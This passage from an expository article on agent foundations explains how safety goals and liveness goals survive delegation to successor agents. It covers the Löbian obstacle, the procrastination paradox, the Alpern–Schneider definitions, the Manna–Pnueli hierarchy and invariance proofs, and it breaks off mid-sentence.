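# Safety goals and liveness goals when an agent delegates to successors

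## What does it mean to hand a goal to a successor?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. Agents often leave part of that pursuit to a later agent. A program may write a second program, rewrite its own code, or stay as it is and rely on its future self to carry on. In each case, the agent that acts at the next step is the *successor*. An endless sequence of agents, each of which decides whether to leave matters to the next, is a *chain*. Researchers in agent foundations study delegation with mathematical models, and one of their puzzles is that the form of a goal affects how well it survives the handover. A *safety goal*, which requires that something never happens, passes down a long chain fairly easily. A *liveness goal* requires that something happens eventually, so every agent in the chain can leave the action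 to the next, and it may never be taken.

An example of a safety goal is keeping a vault shut forever, which fails if anyone opens the vault on any day. An example of a liveness goal is getting a button pressed at some point, where a press today and a press in a million years count the same. The button example comes from *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2014), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The vault example is not from that paper.

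### An agent that acts only on proof

Most formal models place the agent outside its world. It sends actions in and gets observations back, and nothing in the world can inspect or alter its workings. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal agent, is one of these, and it assumes that the agent's future versions will keep maximising expected utility. A physical machine has no such guarantee, since outside forces or the machine itself can change its code. Fallenstein and Soares therefore follow Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring in treating an agent's future versions as part of the environment. The agent has to convince itself that those versions will behave well, just as it would with any other object it relies on. This applies even if it leaves its own code unchanged, since that is also a choice of successor.

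The agent cannot usually do this by predicting what the successor will do. It may want a successor because the successor will know more or think for longer, and if it could work out every move in advance, it would have little need of the help. Instead, the agent needs to trust that its future self is applying its intelligence to the right goals, without predicting its exact actions. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of the problems facing an agent inside its own world, calls this "Vingean reflection". The agent therefore needs some general reason for trust, and a mathematical proof is about the strongest it could have.

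Fallenstein and Soares build their agent around this idea. A *fallback policy* fixes a default action for every observation the agent might make. "Do nothing" is their example, on the ground that it is at least unlikely to destroy the world. An intelligent component that nobody fully trusts, the *suggester*, then looks for something better. It returns either an error or an action $a$ together with a formal proof of the inequality

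$$EU(o,a) \ \ge\ EU(o,\pi_{fb}(o)).$$

Here $o$ is what the agent has just observed, $\pi_{fb}(o)$ is the fallback action for that observation, and $EU$ is expected utility, a number between 0 and 1. A *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the agent takes action $a$; otherwise it takes the fallback action. The agent needs a definition of $EU$ precise enough to use in proofs, but never has to calculate it.

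We can easily see from the outside that this agent does at least as well as its fallback policy, because it takes either the fallback action or an action that comes with a proof of being at least as good. This argument assumes that everything provable from the verifier's axioms is true.

*Goedel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a precursor to this design, a program that may rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs, once it has proved that an immediate rewrite brings higher utility than leaving the code alone. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) calls this a "proof-carrying gate" and examines which improvements it misses. The paper gives a program a score of 1 if it halts on input 0 and outputs 1, and a score of 0 otherwise. Confirming that a new program improves on an old one requires confirming that the old one will never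 output 1 on input 0, and no procedure can list all the cases in which that holds. A procedure can, however, list everything that a fixed set of axioms proves. The axioms therefore cannot prove every real improvement, and the gate rejects infinitely many good updates.

With successors, the agent gets stuck on rewrites that look obviously harmless. This is more annoying than missing only obscure updates, which might be a tolerable cost.

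### What the agent must prove about its successor

Suppose the suggested action would replace the agent with a successor of the same design, with its own suggester, fallback policy and verifier. To accept, the present agent needs a proof that the successor is at least as good as the agent's present fallback action. Fallenstein and Soares first assume the agent can prove, as a fact about the environment, that if the successor only ever took its own fallback actions, the result would be at least as good as the agent's present fallback. The agent then also needs a proof that the successor does at least as well as the successor's own fallback policy.

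The agent cannot yet justify this second step, although it seems only to repeat the earlier argument one moment later. Whatever the successor observes, it either takes its fallback action or takes an action for which its verifier has checked a proof that the action is at least as good as the fallback. The present agent can confirm this by reading the successor's source code. But to conclude that the action is in fact at least as good, the agent must infer that a statement is true because a proof of it exists, and it is not yet entitled to that inference. Explaining why requires a few notions from logic.

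### Theory, consistency, soundness and reflection

A *theory* is a set of axioms that a program can list. The standard example for whole numbers is Peano arithmetic, or PA. Its axioms describe zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication, and include induction: if 0 has a property, and n + 1 has it whenever n does, then every whole number has it. ZFC, a much stronger theory, consists of the usual axioms of set theory and is enough for all ordinary mathematics.

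A *proof* is a finite list of sentences in which each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. PA's proof of 1 + 1 = 2 is short: 1 + 1 is the number after 1 + 0, 1 + 0 is 1, and the number after 1 is 2. A theory "proves" a sentence if such a list exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

A theory is *consistent* if it never proves both a sentence and its negation. For example, PA becomes inconsistent if we add the axiom 1 + 1 = 3. In standard logic, an inconsistent theory proves every sentence, so a verifier that used one could approve any action.

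*Soundness* is a stronger requirement than consistency. A theory is sound if all its theorems are true, and a consistent theory can have false theorems. An exercise in the course notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* gives an example. Numbers can encode proofs, so "PA is inconsistent" can be written as a sentence about numbers, namely that some number encodes a PA proof of a contradiction. If PA is consistent, adding this sentence to it as an axiom gives a theory that is still consistent (by Gödel's theorem, below) but unsound, because the new axiom is false. Anyone who believed this theory would expect a search through all PA proofs to find a contradiction eventually. The search would go on forever, and its failure so far would never refute the axiom.

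The last notion is *reflection*, the principle that if a theory proves a sentence, the sentence is true. In symbols, for a theory $T$ and a sentence $\varphi$,

$$\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi,$$

where $\Box_T\varphi$ abbreviates "$T$ proves $\varphi$". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* explains, a theory has no way to express its own soundness in a single sentence, because its language cannot define truth for that same language. Reflection therefore comes as a scheme with one instance for each $\varphi$. Some instances are harmless. "If PA proves 1 + 1 = 2, then 1 + 1 = 2" is itself a theorem of PA, for the dull reason that PA proves 1 + 1 = 2 anyway. Put 0 = 1 in place of $\varphi$, though, and the instance amounts to the claim that $T$ is consistent.

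### Why the agent cannot just assume that the successor is right

Reflection is the missing step. If the agent's theory $T$ contained reflection for the successor's theory, the agent could infer "the successor is right" from "the successor has a proof" and accept the rewrite. Ideally both would use the same theory, since an agent improving a small part of itself would hardly want to change its axioms as well, but two theorems are obstacles to this.

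Gödel's second incompleteness theorem states that a consistent theory with a modest amount of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Löb's theorem, from 1955, is sharper. For any such theory $T$ and any sentence $\varphi$:

$$\text{if } T \text{ proves } (\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi), \text{ then } T \text{ proves } \varphi.$$

Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, distinguishes the fact that $T$ proves $\varphi$, which is stated from outside $T$, from $\Box_T\varphi$, an arithmetical sentence that can occur inside $T$'s own proofs. The notation tends to blur this distinction. By Löb's theorem, if $T$ proves the implication $\Box_T\varphi \to \varphi$, then $T$ proves $\varphi$. Gödel's result is the special case in which $\varphi$ is a contradiction.

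A theory proves reflection only for the sentences it already proves, where reflection adds nothing. If PA leaves a sentence undecided, it also cannot prove that a PA proof of that sentence would be correct. This is a serious problem for an agent with a successor, because the successor will meet observations that the agent has not met and prove things about actions that the agent has not considered, and these are the cases in which the agent wanted to rely on the successor's judgement.

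The agent's designers can write down a theory that extends ZFC and includes the reflection principle for itself as an axiom, but Fallenstein and Soares point out that such a theory proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Löb's theorem shows the problem for the agent more directly, since it implies that the theory proves every possible action is at least as good as the successor's fallback action. In the vault example, a suggester could then offer "open it" with a valid proof, and the verifier would accept it.

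None of this gives the designers reason to doubt ZFC. Gödel's theorem concerns what a theory can prove about itself, and people may have excellent grounds for trusting a theory without deriving those grounds from its axioms. The designers could pass on some of this trust by giving the agent a stronger theory, say ZFC plus reflection for ZFC, which would let it accept a successor that uses plain ZFC. But the agent would still have no argument for accepting a successor that uses the stronger theory.

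*Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (Weaver, 2013) gives a simple example of the difficulty. A machine may perform some action once it has established a sentence $A$. It builds an assistant that reasons in the same theory and asks it to report when it has proved $A$. When the assistant reports success, the machine knows that $A$ is provable but cannot conclude $A$. It has to fetch the proof and check it line by line, even though it already knows the check will succeed.

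Weaver grants that letting the machine act on "$A$ is provable" as well as on $A$ takes care of the scene with the assistant, but he shows that this does not go far enough. The machine might prove "either $A$ holds or $A$ is provable" without proving either half, and then it may not act, even though either half alone would allow it to. It might also prove that every case of a general claim is provable and still be unable to derive the general claim. In the vault example, the machine might know that for every day there is a proof that the vault is shut on that day, yet have no proof that the vault is always shut.

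Researchers call this problem the *Löbian obstacle*, and it extends beyond theories of arithmetic. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) derives it from standard assumptions about knowledge and about belief that underlie many models in game theory and philosophy. These assumptions lead to inconsistency once the logic allows sentences that refer to themselves. The underlying reason, according to Patrick LaVictoire's introduction to Löb's theorem (announced in MIRI's *New report*, 2015), is that the theorem captures the basic kind of self-reference that arises when an algorithm treats its own output as part of the universe. An agent does this when it treats its future versions as part of its environment.

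### The button that nobody presses

Fallenstein and Soares argue that an agent that reasons more loosely could still come to harm by trusting its successor, so the problem is not an artefact of formal proof. They illustrate this with the story of the button, which uses hardly any logic.

An agent wants someone to press a button and does not care when. It can press now, or it can do nothing, in which case its code stays the same and it will face the same choice at the next step. It reasons that if it does not press now, then at the next step it will either press or have found a good argument that the button gets pressed eventually even if it waits again. Either way the button gets pressed, so it concludes that waiting does no harm.

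The agent waits. At the next step it has the same code, goal and options, so it reasons the same way and waits again. This repeats at every later step, and nobody ever presses the button.

Fallenstein and Soares call this the *procrastination paradox*, after the person who is always about to get round to some piece of work. The name is also the title of a workshop note by Yudkowsky. The agent again relies on the step from "my successor will have an argument" to "the argument will be right". Each agent in the chain trusts the next one this far, and so puts the job off. Fallenstein and Soares add that the agent's inner workings hardly matter, since the paradox requires only enough trust in the successor's reasoning. They also report that almost the same paradox arises in a system that uses probabilities instead of proofs and was designed in part to get around the Löbian obstacle.

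Suppose an agent that uses ZFC and has no reflection for ZFC faces the same choice. Its fallback action is to press the button, and it may wait only if the suggester supplies a proof that waiting is at least as good as pressing. The argument for waiting depends on trust that the agent does not have, so the proof fails and the agent presses. The same inability that stopped it from accepting a harmless rewrite leads it to press the button, as it should. Fallenstein and Soares therefore describe the Löbian obstacle as ZFC's way of solving the procrastination paradox, and they warn that any solution to the obstacle must avoid bringing the paradox back.

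The rescue depends on the choice of fallback, though this is an inference from the paper's set-up and not a point made in the paper. If the fallback were to wait, lack of trust would no longer force the agent to press. A proof that pressing is at least as good as waiting would be easy to find, because a press already earns the highest possible utility, but the suggester would have to propose it.

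Distrust has no such useful side effect for the vault. Suppose the agent's fallback is to switch off with the door shut. If it cannot trust a successor of its own kind, it will switch off and the vault will be safe, but the agent will have given up whatever else the successor could have done while guarding it. More trust would be useful here. Full reflection cannot provide it, because it makes the agent's theory inconsistent, and an inconsistent theory permits opening the vault as readily as ignoring the button. But suppose some weaker, consistent form of trust were available, and each guardian kept the door shut for its own day and left the next day to its successor. The vault would then stay shut forever, and every guardian's confidence in the next would be justified. If every agent at the button leaves the pressing to its successor with the same confidence, the button is never pressed.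 Why does relying on the next agent keep the vault shut but fail to get the button pressed?

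## What separates a safety goal from a liveness goal?

The vault goal and the button goal fail in different ways. If someone opens the vault on day 12, the vault goal fails that day, and nothing afterwards can undo the failure. If nobody ever presses the button, the button goal fails too, but not on any particular day, because on every day a later press could still have achieved it. Computer scientists encountered this difference in the 1970s, when they tried to prove that programs work. Their definitions apply to anything with a history, including a chain of agents.

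### Programs that never stop

In 1967 Robert Floyd published a way to prove two facts about a program meant to run once and then stop. *Partial correctness* means that the program's output is right if it stops, and *termination* means that it does stop. In *A Retrospective of Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (2024) recalls wanting similar proofs for programs in which several processes run at the same time. Few of these need to stop, so he had to generalise both notions.

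In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) generalises partial correctness to safety (something will not happen) and termination to liveness (something must happen). Partial correctness means that the program never stops with a wrong output. The names come from the theory of Petri nets, an older way of modelling concurrent systems, where they have somewhat different meanings.

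In Lamport's main example, a producer puts messages into a buffer and a consumer takes them out. The buffer has room for $b$ messages, and the safety property is that it always holds between 0 and $b$ messages. Lamport can prove this while allowing runs in which only one process ever gets a turn, because an idle process cannot violate the property. To prove liveness, he has to exclude such runs, because a process that never gets a turn never does its job.

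A system can meet a safety requirement by doing nothing. *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties* (Manna and Pnueli, 1990) gives the classic example of a specification that leaves out liveness. It requires only that two processes never use a shared resource at the same time, so a program that never lets either process use the resource meets it.

The informal 1977 wording leaves some doubt about which goals are safety goals and which are liveness goals. For example, "The button does not stay unpressed forever" is phrased as something that will not happen, but it means the same as the button goal. Lamport defined safety rigorously in 1984, and Alpern and Schneider did the same for liveness in *Defining Liveness* (1985).

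### The two definitions

Let $S$ be the set of possible world states. A *history* is an infinite sequence of states, and $S^\omega$ is the set of all histories. If a run stops, Alpern and Schneider repeat its last state forever so that it also counts as a history. The set $S^*$ contains all finite sequences of states, which are the possible beginnings of a history. A *property* $P$ is a set of histories, and $\sigma \models P$ means that the history $\sigma$ belongs to $P$. Here, a goal is the property consisting of all histories that achieve it.

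The property $P$ is a safety property if

$$\forall \sigma \in S^\omega:\ \ \sigma \not\models P \ \Rightarrow\ \exists i \ge 0\ \ \forall \beta \in S^\omega:\ \sigma_i\beta \not\models P.$$

Here $\forall$ means "for every", $\exists$ means "there is", $\not\models$ means "does not achieve" and $\Rightarrow$ means "implies". The sequence $\sigma_i$ is the first $i$ states of $\sigma$, and $\sigma_i\beta$ is the history that starts with those states and continues with $\beta$. In words, for every history that does not achieve $P$, there is a number $i$ such that every history starting with the same first $i$ states also does not achieve $P$.

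The vault has one state for each day, either "shut" or "open". A history that violates the goal has an open day, say day 12. With $i = 12$, every history that starts with the same 12 days also has an open day, so the vault goal is a safety goal. The button goal fails this test. The history in which everyone waits forever violates it, but for any $i$, the first $i$ days of that history can still continue with a press on the next day, which satisfies the goal.

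The property $P$ is a liveness property if

$$\forall \alpha \in S^*\ \ \exists \beta \in S^\omega:\ \alpha\beta \models P.$$

A goal $P$ is a liveness goal if every finite beginning $\alpha$ has an infinite continuation $\beta$ such that the two together achieve $P$. The button goal is a liveness goal because, however long the agents in a chain have waited, they can still achieve it by pressing the button now. The vault goal is not a liveness goal, because once the vault has been open for a day, no continuation can achieve it.

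The only goal that meets both definitions is the trivial one that every history achieves. If a history violated a goal of both kinds, some finite beginning of that history would be past repair by the definition of safety, but the definition of liveness says that no finite beginning is ever past repair. Most goals with several parts meet neither definition.

In these definitions, the "bad thing" that a safety property forbids must happen at an identifiable point, but the "good thing" that a liveness property requires need not. In Alpern and Schneider's example, a process must make progress infinitely often, so the good thing is an infinite collection of events that is not complete at any single moment.

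They also argue that no definition of liveness could reasonably be wider. If some finite beginning ruled the goal out for good, that beginning would be a bad thing that the goal forbids, and the goal would be partly a safety goal. They consider and reject one narrower definition, *absolute liveness*, which requires that at least one history achieves the goal and that any such history still achieves it after we put any finite stretch in front. "Every request eventually gets an answer" is not absolutely live. A history without requests achieves it, but if we put one request in front, that request never gets an answer.

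The button goal passes even the stricter test. Alpern and Schneider do not discuss agents, but this result applies to a chain of them. An agent that inherits the unpressed button on day 1,000 has the same goal as the first agent, because the 999 days of waiting do not change what counts as success.

### Histories that are close together

Both definitions have a geometrical reading, which Alpern and Schneider credit to Gordon Plotkin. Two histories are close if they agree for a long time before they first differ. Manna and Pnueli define the distance between two histories as $2^{-j}$, where $j$ is the first position at which they differ (counting from 0), though any measure that shrinks to zero as $j$ grows would work. A set of histories is *closed* if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members. A set is *dense* if it has members arbitrarily close to every history. The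 safety properties are exactly the closed sets, and the liveness properties are exactly the dense sets.

Manna and Pnueli illustrate limits with a sequence of histories made of the letters *a* and *b*. Let *a* be a day of waiting and *b* a day of pressing. The sequence then runs as follows:

$$bbbb\ldots,\quad abbb\ldots,\quad aabb\ldots,\quad aaab\ldots,\quad \ldots\ \to\ aaaa\ldots$$

Each history on the list achieves the button goal, but the first press comes one day later than in the history before it. The list converges to the history in which nobody ever presses the button, which does not achieve the goal, so the goal is not closed. Manna and Pnueli do not apply this to delegation, but the sequence has the same structure as the procrastination paradox. The vault goal is closed, because if a list of histories in which the vault stays shut converges, the vault stays shut in the limit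 too.

### Splitting a mixed goal

Alpern and Schneider's first theorem is that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any goal can therefore be split into a safety goal and a liveness goal, and a history achieves the original goal exactly when it achieves both.

The proof builds the two parts. Let $\overline{P}$ be the smallest closed set that contains $P$. It consists of the histories in which success never becomes impossible at any finite point, and it is a safety property. Let $L$ contain every history except those in $\overline{P}$ that fail to achieve $P$:

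$$L = S^\omega \setminus (\overline{P} \setminus P), \qquad P = \overline{P} \cap L.$$

The equation on the right holds because removing everything outside $P$ from $\overline{P}$ leaves only $P$. To see that $L$ is dense, suppose it is not. Then some finite beginning has continuations that all lie outside $L$, and therefore in $\overline{P}$ but not in $P$. Removing these histories from $\overline{P}$ would leave a smaller closed set that still contains $P$, which contradicts the fact that $\overline{P}$ is the smallest such set.

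In the goal "press the button eventually, and never before the room is empty", the second condition means that no press may come before the first moment the room is empty. The goal's safety part $\overline{P}$ is "nobody presses before the room has been empty". A premature press violates this part immediately. As long as nobody has pressed too early, the whole goal can still be met, because the room may still empty and someone may still press.

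The liveness part $L$ contains the histories that achieve the whole goal and those in which the goal became hopeless at some point. Here, only a premature press makes the goal hopeless. So $L$ contains every history in which someone presses, whether the first press is proper or premature. The recipe therefore splits the goal into "nobody presses too early" and "somebody presses", as most people would have done by hand.

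If an agent presses on day 3 with people still inside, the safety part fails that day. If the room empties on day 5 and no agent ever presses, only the liveness part fails. The same is true if the room never empties and scrupulous agents never press, though it would be odd to blame them.

Alpern and Schneider's 1985 definitions count every sequence of states as possible, including one in which the room empties after a thousand years, whether or not the world permits it. *Checking Properties within Fairness and Behavior Abstractions* uses *relative* liveness and safety, which are defined using only the histories that a given system allows. If the system allows all histories, these are the same as Alpern and Schneider's liveness and safety.

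Suppose that the button can break and that nobody can mend it. If it breaks before anyone presses it, no continuation that this world allows includes a press, so "someone eventually presses" is no longer a liveness goal relative to this world.

### Why two attainable goals can be jointly out of reach

Alpern and Schneider also proved that if the world has at least two possible states, every property is the intersection of two liveness properties, even a pure safety property such as the vault goal.

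To prove this, let $a$ and $b$ be two different states. Let $L_a$ be the set of histories that consist only of $a$ from some point on, and let $L_b$ be the same for $b$. Both sets are dense because any finite beginning can be followed by $a$ forever or by $b$ forever. Adding histories to a dense set leaves it dense, so $P \cup L_a$ and $P \cup L_b$ are both liveness properties. A history that belongs to both must be in $P$, because $L_a$ and $L_b$ have no history in common.

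For the vault, let $a$ be "shut" and $b$ be "open". Then $P \cup L_a$ is the goal "from some day on, the vault stays shut", which includes the case where it is shut from the start. $P \cup L_b$ is the goal "the vault is always shut, or from some day on it stays open". Nobody would set this second goal, but it meets the definition. Suppose someone opens the vault on day 12. Both goals are still attainable, the first by shutting the door for good and the second by leaving it open for good. But meeting both is equivalent to meeting the vault goal, which became unattainable on day 12.

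The theorem shows that judging a goal by its parts can mislead. If a designer divides a goal into several liveness goals and gives each to a different successor, each successor could truthfully report every day that its own goal is still within reach, even though the combined goal is already lost. This example is an application of the theorem and does not appear in the 1985 paper. Safety goals do not have this defect, because requiring several of them together gives another safety goal, and any failure shows at a finite point. Plotkin disliked the definition of liveness because two liveness properties can combine into a property that is not a liveness property.

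In a related complaint in 1990, Frank Dederichs and Rainer Weber called it an anomaly that a liveness property, which should constrain only infinite behaviour, can implicitly rule out finite behaviour as well. The simplest case is probably a safety goal "nobody touches the button" combined with a liveness goal "somebody presses the button". Each goal is fine alone, but they can't both be met, so together they rule out even a first day on which nobody touches the button. Dederichs and Weber proposed that specifications should always pair a safety property with a liveness property that excludes no finite beginning the safety property allows. Such pairs are called *machine closed*.

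Abadi, Alpern and colleagues (1991), in *Preserving Liveness*, agree that most reasonable specifications will have this form, and they cite an earlier remark that it keeps a scheduler from reaching a point where it can no longer meet the specification. But they would still allow other specifications, because some high-level ones are simpler without the restriction and the usual methods for proving that one specification implements another can destroy machine closure. They think the difficulty comes from liveness itself and that a cleverer definition would not remove it. Still, the previous theorem's split into $\overline{P}$ and $L$ always gives a machine-closed pair as long as the goal is achievable, since every beginning that $\overline{P}$ allows has a continuation in $P$.

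### Goals whose wording misleads

People often summarise safety as "bad things don't happen" and liveness as "good things do happen". There is some reason to associate safety with prohibitions. *Security Science (SecSci), Basic Concepts and Mathematical Foundations* (2025) observes that a requirement for certain events to occur corresponds to an open set, so the negation of that requirement corresponds to a closed one. But wording a goal as a negative doesn't make it a safety goal. Alpern and Schneider describe termination, which is a liveness property, as the requirement that a program does not run forever.

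A goal worded without a negative can still be a safety goal. "Every answer that the program gives is right" is partial correctness, a safety property, because one wrong answer refutes it for good. Teodorescu (2026) uses this example in *Composable Correctness and Progress Guarantees* to argue that the wording of a property is not enough to classify it. "Someone presses the button by day 100" sounds like liveness because it demands an action, but it is a safety goal because no continuation can repair the failure if day 100 ends without a press.

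Wayne's *Safety and Liveness Properties* gives two requirements that differ by one word. "Every client receives each message at most once" is a safety property, and a second delivery violates it even if it comes twenty steps after the first. "Every client receives each message at least once" is a liveness property, because a message that has not arrived may still be on its way. People usually want "exactly once", which combines the two, and applying the theorem separates them again.

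Wayne also gives an example that falls outside the scheme, "if I roll a die, I might get a 6". Alpern and Schneider define a property as a set of individual histories, and no single history shows what else might have happened. For a chain of agents, "it is always possible to press the button" is a goal of this kind. The chain that waits forever can achieve this goal without ever pressing the button, so the goal is a poor substitute for requiring that someone press it.

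A finite history can confirm the goal of eventually pressing the button but can never refute it. If an agent presses the button on day 40, the goal is achieved whatever happens next. If nobody has pressed it yet, the history doesn't settle whether anyone will, however many days have passed. The reverse is true of the vault goal, because one open day refutes it but no number of shut days confirms it.

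*Semantics for Linear-time Temporal Logic with Finite Observations* (2024) classifies properties by whether a finite beginning can confirm or refute them. A finite beginning can always refute a safety property that fails, but can never refute a liveness property. Properties whose success a finite beginning can always confirm are called *co-safety* or *guarantee* properties. The button goal is both a liveness property and a guarantee property, and examples like this make the two notions easy to confuse.

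In practice, people rarely treat "eventually" as open-ended. Wayne notes that specifications have implicit timescales, so a message about meeting for brunch has failed if it arrives ten days late. Reading the requirement this way is sensible, but it replaces a liveness goal with a safety goal.

### Always, at some time, infinitely often, for ever after

Liveness goals can differ greatly from each other. A single press satisfies "someone presses the button", but no finite history can confirm that "someone presses the button on infinitely many days". Manna and Pnueli therefore propose a finer classification. They take a condition on a history's finite beginnings, one that is easy to understand and check, and classify goals by how many of those beginnings must meet it.

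If every finite prefix of a run must meet a given condition, the result is a *safety* property, in the same sense as before. If at least one prefix must, it is a *guarantee* property. If infinitely many must, it is a *recurrence* property. If all but finitely many must, so that the condition holds from some point on, it is a *persistence* property.

A goal is a safety goal exactly when its negation is a guarantee goal. For example, the negation of "nobody ever presses" is "somebody presses". Likewise, a goal is a recurrence goal exactly when its negation is a persistence goal. The negation of "someone presses on infinitely many days" is "from some day on, nobody presses".

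Unlike the division into safety and liveness, Manna and Pnueli's classes form a hierarchy, in which every safety property and every guarantee property is also both a recurrence property and a persistence property. A guarantee goal need not be a liveness goal. For example, pressing the button, but not before the room has been empty, is a guarantee goal because nothing can undo its success once the first press comes at a permitted time. It is not a liveness goal because a premature press makes success impossible. Manna and Pnueli show that if a goal belongs to the guarantee, recurrence or persistence class, its liveness part can be chosen from the same class.

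Some goals belong to both of the lowest classes, safety and guarantee. "Someone presses by day 100" is one example, because a watcher can either confirm or refute it by the end of day 100. Spot, a current software tool for temporal logic (the formal language for statements about time), sorts formulas into Manna and Pnueli's classes and has a separate label for formulas that belong to both.

Recurrence goals, such as pressing the button infinitely often, are much harder for a watcher to settle. Manna and Pnueli show that every recurrence property is the intersection of an infinite list of guarantee properties, which for the button are "at least one press", "at least two presses", and so on. Each press completes one item and leaves infinitely many, so the chain faces the original button problem again after every press. *Quantitative Safety and Liveness* (2023) gives "infinitely often" and "from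 some time on for ever" as examples of properties that are live and whose negations are also live, so neither kind of goal has succeeded or failed at any finite point.

### The same goals as sentences about numbers

An agent that acts on proofs needs its goal stated as a sentence that its theory can express. Suppose that the world, including its agents, is computable, so that a program can work out from the number $n$ what happens on day $n$. Let $A(n)$ mean "the vault is shut on day $n$" and $B(n)$ mean "someone presses the button on day $n$". A program can check both conditions, so the goals can be written as sentences of arithmetic.

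| Class | Example | Arithmetical form | Name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | The vault is always shut | For every $n$, $A(n)$ | Π1 |
| Guarantee | Someone presses the button at some time | For some $n$, $B(n)$ | Σ1 |
| Recurrence | Someone presses the button infinitely often | For every $m$ there is an $n > m$ with $B(n)$ | Π2 |
| Persistence | From some time on, the vault is shut for ever | There is an $m$ such that for every $n > m$, $A(n)$ | Σ2 |

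The letter Π marks a sentence that begins with "for every", and Σ marks one that begins with "for some". The number counts the alternating blocks of these phrases before the checkable condition. Manna and Pnueli already attach these labels to their classes, with the phrases ranging over the finite beginnings of a history. In a computable world, the length of a beginning determines its contents, so the phrases can range over numbers instead.

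The link between safety and Π1 depends on the condition being checkable. *Computability Classes for Enforcement Mechanisms* (Hamlen, Morrisett and Schneider, 2006) proves a version of this link for security monitors, which watch an untrusted program and step in when its next action would break a policy. The Π1 policies are exactly those that apply to each run separately, where every violation already shows in some finite beginning of the run and a program can test any finite beginning for violations. One direction of the proof uses a search through the finite beginnings of all the untrusted program's possible runs, which halts if it finds a violation and otherwise goes on forever.

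If the test did not have to be computable, even "the program eventually halts" would count as a policy of this kind. In Hamlen and colleagues' model, the monitor can read the text of the program it watches. A monitor that was not limited to computable tests could determine from the text alone that a program will never halt and reject the program at its first step, but no actual monitor can do this for every program.

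Likewise, in a computable world, once the code of all the agents is fixed, only one history can occur, and it is settled whether anyone ever presses the button. No finite stretch of history can rule out a press in the sense that nobody can rule one out by watching, or by simulating the world day by day, for a finite time. A finite proof can sometimes do so. If every agent in the chain has the same code, and that code plainly waits whenever the button is still unpressed, a short proof by induction shows that nobody ever presses it and so refutes the button goal for this chain.

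## Why does a prohibition survive a chain of successors?

Each guardian of the vault must keep the door shut on its own day and leave the vault to a successor that will take on the same two duties. If every guardian does both, nobody ever opens the door. The proof is a few lines long and requires reasoning only one step ahead, however long the chain is.

### The invariance argument

An *invariant* is a condition on the state of the world that stays true once it is true. To prove that a system never violates a safety goal, it is enough to find a condition $I$ such that:

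1. $I$ holds in the first state;
2. if $I$ holds in some state, it still holds after any step that the system can take from there;
3. the goal permits every state in which $I$ holds.

By the first two points, $I$ holds at the start and after every step. By the third, none of these states violates the goal. *Adequate Proof Principles for Invariance and Liveness Properties of Concurrent Programs* (Manna and Pnueli, 1984) establishes invariants by checking that every atomic instruction of a program (one that runs as an indivisible step) preserves them. Checking instructions saves a lot of work because a program has a finite list of them but may have infinitely many possible runs.

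*Recognizing Safety and Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1986) formally explained the link between safety and this style of proof, which had until then rested on practical experience. The method works because any violation of a safety goal happens at some finite step, and the step-by-step argument covers every step. It does not work for the goal that someone eventually presses the button. Every agent that waits preserves the invariant "someone can still press the button", but that invariant also holds forever if nobody ever presses it. Liveness goals need a different kind of proof, based on a quantity that cannot keep decreasing forever.

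For the vault, the invariant has to cover both the door and the agent in charge. A suitable one is "the door is shut, and the agent in charge is careful", where a careful agent never opens the door and never appoints an agent that is not careful. Building a successor is a step like any other, so it must preserve this invariant. "The door is shut" alone satisfies the first and third points but not the second, because a guardian could keep the door shut and then appoint a successor whose first step is to open it.

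This definition of "careful" is circular. *An angle of attack on Open Problem #1* describes a game with the same regress. An opponent offers the player a series of programs, and if the player accepts one, that program chooses the player's move in the next round. The opponent wants the player to self-destruct. The player should therefore accept only programs that do not self-destruct and that accept only programs that do not self-destruct, and so on.

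We can remove the circularity by calling an agent careful if no finite chain of appointments starting with it leads to an open door. A careful agent's successors are also careful, because if a chain starting with a successor led to an open door, so would the same chain with the agent added at the front. We only need to consider finite chains, because if the door ever opens, it does so after finitely many handovers. Finite chains can't show that the button will never be pressed, however, because a press could still follow any finite chain of agents that wait.

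This argument is made from outside the chain and assumes that each guardian appoints only careful successors. A guardian inside the chain has to establish that its own successor is careful. If it acts only on proof, it runs into the Löbian obstacle. It knows that the successor will have proofs, but it cannot conclude that what they prove is true.

### Why consistency is enough

For safety goals, a modest form of trust is enough to avoid the obstacle. In a computable world, a safety goal is a Π1 sentence, and if a consistent theory containing Peano arithmetic (PA) proves a Π1 sentence, that sentence is true.

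Let $T$ be such a theory, and let $\varphi$ be the sentence "for every $n$, $A(n)$", where a program can check $A(n)$ for any given $n$. Suppose $T$ proves $\varphi$ but $\varphi$ is false. Then $A(k)$ is false for some number $k$, and a program that checks $A(k)$ stops after finitely many steps with the answer "no". Since $T$ contains PA, it can reproduce this computation line by line, so it proves that $A(k)$ is false. But $T$ also proves $A(k)$, because $A(k)$ follows from $\varphi$. So $T$ is inconsistent.

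In the vault example, suppose the successor's theory proves that the vault is always shut, but somebody opens it on day 12. A simulation of the first 12 days would show the open door, and the successor's theory can carry out this simulation as a proof. The theory therefore also proves that the vault is open on day 12, which makes it inconsistent.

The theory does not have to be sound. Adding "PA is inconsistent" to PA gives a consistent but unsound theory. An agent that used this theory would be wrong about arithmetic, but if the agent proved that some action keeps the vault shut for ever, it would be right. Its mistake is a Σ1 sentence, which no single counterexample can refute. The button goal has the same form, so the agent's proof that someone will press the button would deserve much less confidence.

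The present agent has to go through this argument in its own theory. PA is strong enough for that, as Fallenstein, in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, explains. If a Π1 sentence is false, it has a counterexample, and PA can prove that there is then a PA proof that checks the counterexample. Write $\mathrm{Con}(T)$ for the arithmetical sentence "$T$ proves no contradiction". For every Π1 sentence $\varphi$, PA proves

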